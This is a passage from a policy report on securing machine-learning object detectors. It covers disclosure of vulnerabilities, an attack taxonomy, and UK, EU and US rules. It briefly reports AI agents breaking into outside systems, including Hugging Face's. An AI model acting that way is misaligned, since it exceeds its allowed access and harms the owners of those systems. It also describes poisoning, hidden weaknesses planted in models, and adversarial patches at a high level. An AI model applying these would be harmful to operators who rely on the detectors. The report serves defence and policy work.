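The other approach is to look for inputs unlike the training data, for example by checking the probability of the model's top class. A low probability normally suggests that the model is unsure. But a vanishing attack may leave no box to check, and an attack that creates false objects can give them high scores. The NCSC claims only that such detection may reveal adversarial attacks in some cases.

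### Reporting a weakness

In Principle 4.3, the NCSC advises organisations to give outsiders a clear way to report vulnerabilities and to consent to researchers publishing them. It also advises reporting incidents to the appropriate authorities and, where possible, contributing a case study to MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on machine-learning systems.

A useful report on a detector has to let the recipient reproduce the failure. The recipient needs the model version, the altered pictures or printed pattern, how the tester prepared the images, and the results on the same scenes without the attack. Those results show whether the detector would have missed the object anyway. The recipient can then check whether the failure affects the rest of the system or whether a tracker or second sensor corrects it.

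Many real attacks may never be reported. If a detector misses an intruder, it draws no box and raises no alarm, so nobody has an obvious reason to look at the footage. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the UK Foreign Office, points out that states can find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, which creates opportunities for mistrust and miscalculation.

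Under principle 3.2, an operator should be able to investigate a compromise discovered long after it happened, and keeping records helps with this. A log of the detector's output alone would show only that it reported nothing at the time. The operator also needs the original frames, which take more storage and raise privacy questions when the camera films the public.

### Keeping quiet and sharing lessons

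Principle 5.2 asks organisations to share what they learned when they retire a system, including the security incidents it suffered. This is hard to reconcile with principle 1.3. The NCSC is aware of the conflict and refers readers of 4.3 back to 1.3. It says an organisation can usually remove the most sensitive details and still publish enough to help others.

The case for keeping findings secret is stronger for adversarial attacks than for ordinary software flaws. A working perturbation may stay useful to an attacker for years because there is no complete patch, whereas the details of a software flaw are of little use once most users have installed the fix. RAND also found that the perceived vulnerability of AI systems can undermine the credibility of UK defence, which gives a ministry another reason to disclose little.

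Much of the information is already public. Anyone can download YOLOv5 and attack it, so attackers learn little from a warning about its weakness that they couldn't find out themselves in an afternoon. Publication can also correct false confidence, as it did when Li and colleagues retested a published defence. RAND recommends sharing more information with allies, including about incidents and new attack techniques, and conducting a review after each significant incident.

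An operator can follow both principles for most findings by describing the attack and the change that stopped it, while withholding the working pattern and the live system's settings.

The hardest detail to handle is the name of the parent model. Operators who built on the same parent most need the warning, but they can't tell that it applies to them unless a public notice names the model. But publishing the name helps attackers choose a surrogate for attacking the product.

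Under principle 2.1, the NCSC suggests a machine-learning bill of materials, which lists the open-source and third-party components in a product. If suppliers gave these lists to their customers in confidence, an operator who heard about a weakness in a public model could check which of its products contain that model without making the information public. The list would have to record the exact model weights, not just a name such as "YOLOv5". Even then, it would identify only the products worth testing.

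### Seven classes of attack

A later NCSC paper proposes a common language for such reports. According to Digital Watch's summary, it divides attacks on machine learning into seven classes and links them to eight possible goals. The table gives a plausible example of each class for an object detector.

| Class | Example for a detector |
|---|---|
| Model characterisation | Querying a detector to learn about its design |
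| Model inversion | Recovering details of private training photographs |
| Training data poisoning | Adding pictures that make a coloured patch hide objects |
| Malicious model training | Supplying a model with a deliberate hidden weakness |
| Model input manipulation | Altering a picture, or putting a printed pattern in the scene |
| Model artifact manipulation | Changing the file that contains the weights |
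| Model hardware attacks | Causing faults in the chip that runs the detector |

Perturbed images and patches both fit most naturally under model input manipulation, since both reach the detector through its input. Readers can infer little from this class about what an attacker needs. Perturbing images may require breaking into a video stream, whereas a patch can be worn on a shirt. The class also covers attacks with different goals, such as hiding an intruder to evade detection or wasting computing resources, which Phantom Sponges does by flooding NMS with boxes.

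One incident can involve several classes of attack. An attacker might query a detector to learn its design, build a surrogate model, and then use the surrogate to compute an adversarial patch. A report that mentions only the patch would leave out the queries, which may have been the operator's best chance to notice the attack.

The NCSC calls for more research, particularly on hardware attacks and malicious training. It judges dedicated protections to be immature across the whole field. This fits with how poorly filters have performed against adaptive attackers and with the narrow limits of certified defences.

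### What the rules require

None of the NCSC's principles is compulsory. The paper on attack classes also refers readers to the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security and to guidance from ETSI, a European standards body. Under the code, developers are expected to test a system's security before release and encouraged to use independent testers, but the code sets no minimum score under attack. ETSI's baseline standard was developed from the code and takes the same general approach.

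The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the NCSC's principles and Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* among its references. Singapore's guidelines are also voluntary and set no pass mark for a detector.

In the United States, the federal standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks and defences that is meant to inform other standards (NIST, 2025). It can help a buyer and a tester agree on what "evasion" means, but it sets no requirements that a firm could pass or fail. The emphasis is also moving away from cameras, as the draft of a new edition released in November 2026 focuses on AI agents (NIST, 2026). Comments on the draft are due by 18 December.

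The EU AI Act is the exception because it is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures should address threats that include inputs designed to cause mistakes. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test, require an outside tester or set a score to reach. The obligations for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, so it won't cover most of the detectors that defence bodies test.

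Britain may add a duty to report incidents. After AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the government promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says the plans put "no obligation on AI developers" and that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services. Such an operator could report that its camera had missed an intruder, but might need the developer's help to find out why.

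A numerical pass mark would be hard to write well. Suppose a rule required a detector to keep 80% of its clean score under attack. On the CEA benchmark's figures, YOLOX would pass under EBAD and fail badly under OSFD. If the rule specified EBAD at a small budget, a manufacturer could train on that attack. After that training, YOLOv3 would have passed at the small budget and failed at a larger one.

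A rule could instead specify how to run the test. It could require a tester whom the manufacturer doesn't control, give that tester full knowledge of the defences, and make the manufacturer disclose the attacks and scores to its customers. Such a test would cost more than running a fixed program, and two competent testers might still reach different results, but the rule would be harder to satisfy with a weak attack.

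Buyers can set security terms in their contracts without waiting for legislation. The NCSC already advises organisations to hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as suppliers of other software. A warehouse owner buying a new camera system could write an adaptive test into the contract, require the supplier to report any weakness later found in the parent model, and agree in advance who pays for retraining. A large customer is more likely to get such terms than a small shop that buys its cameras off the shelf.
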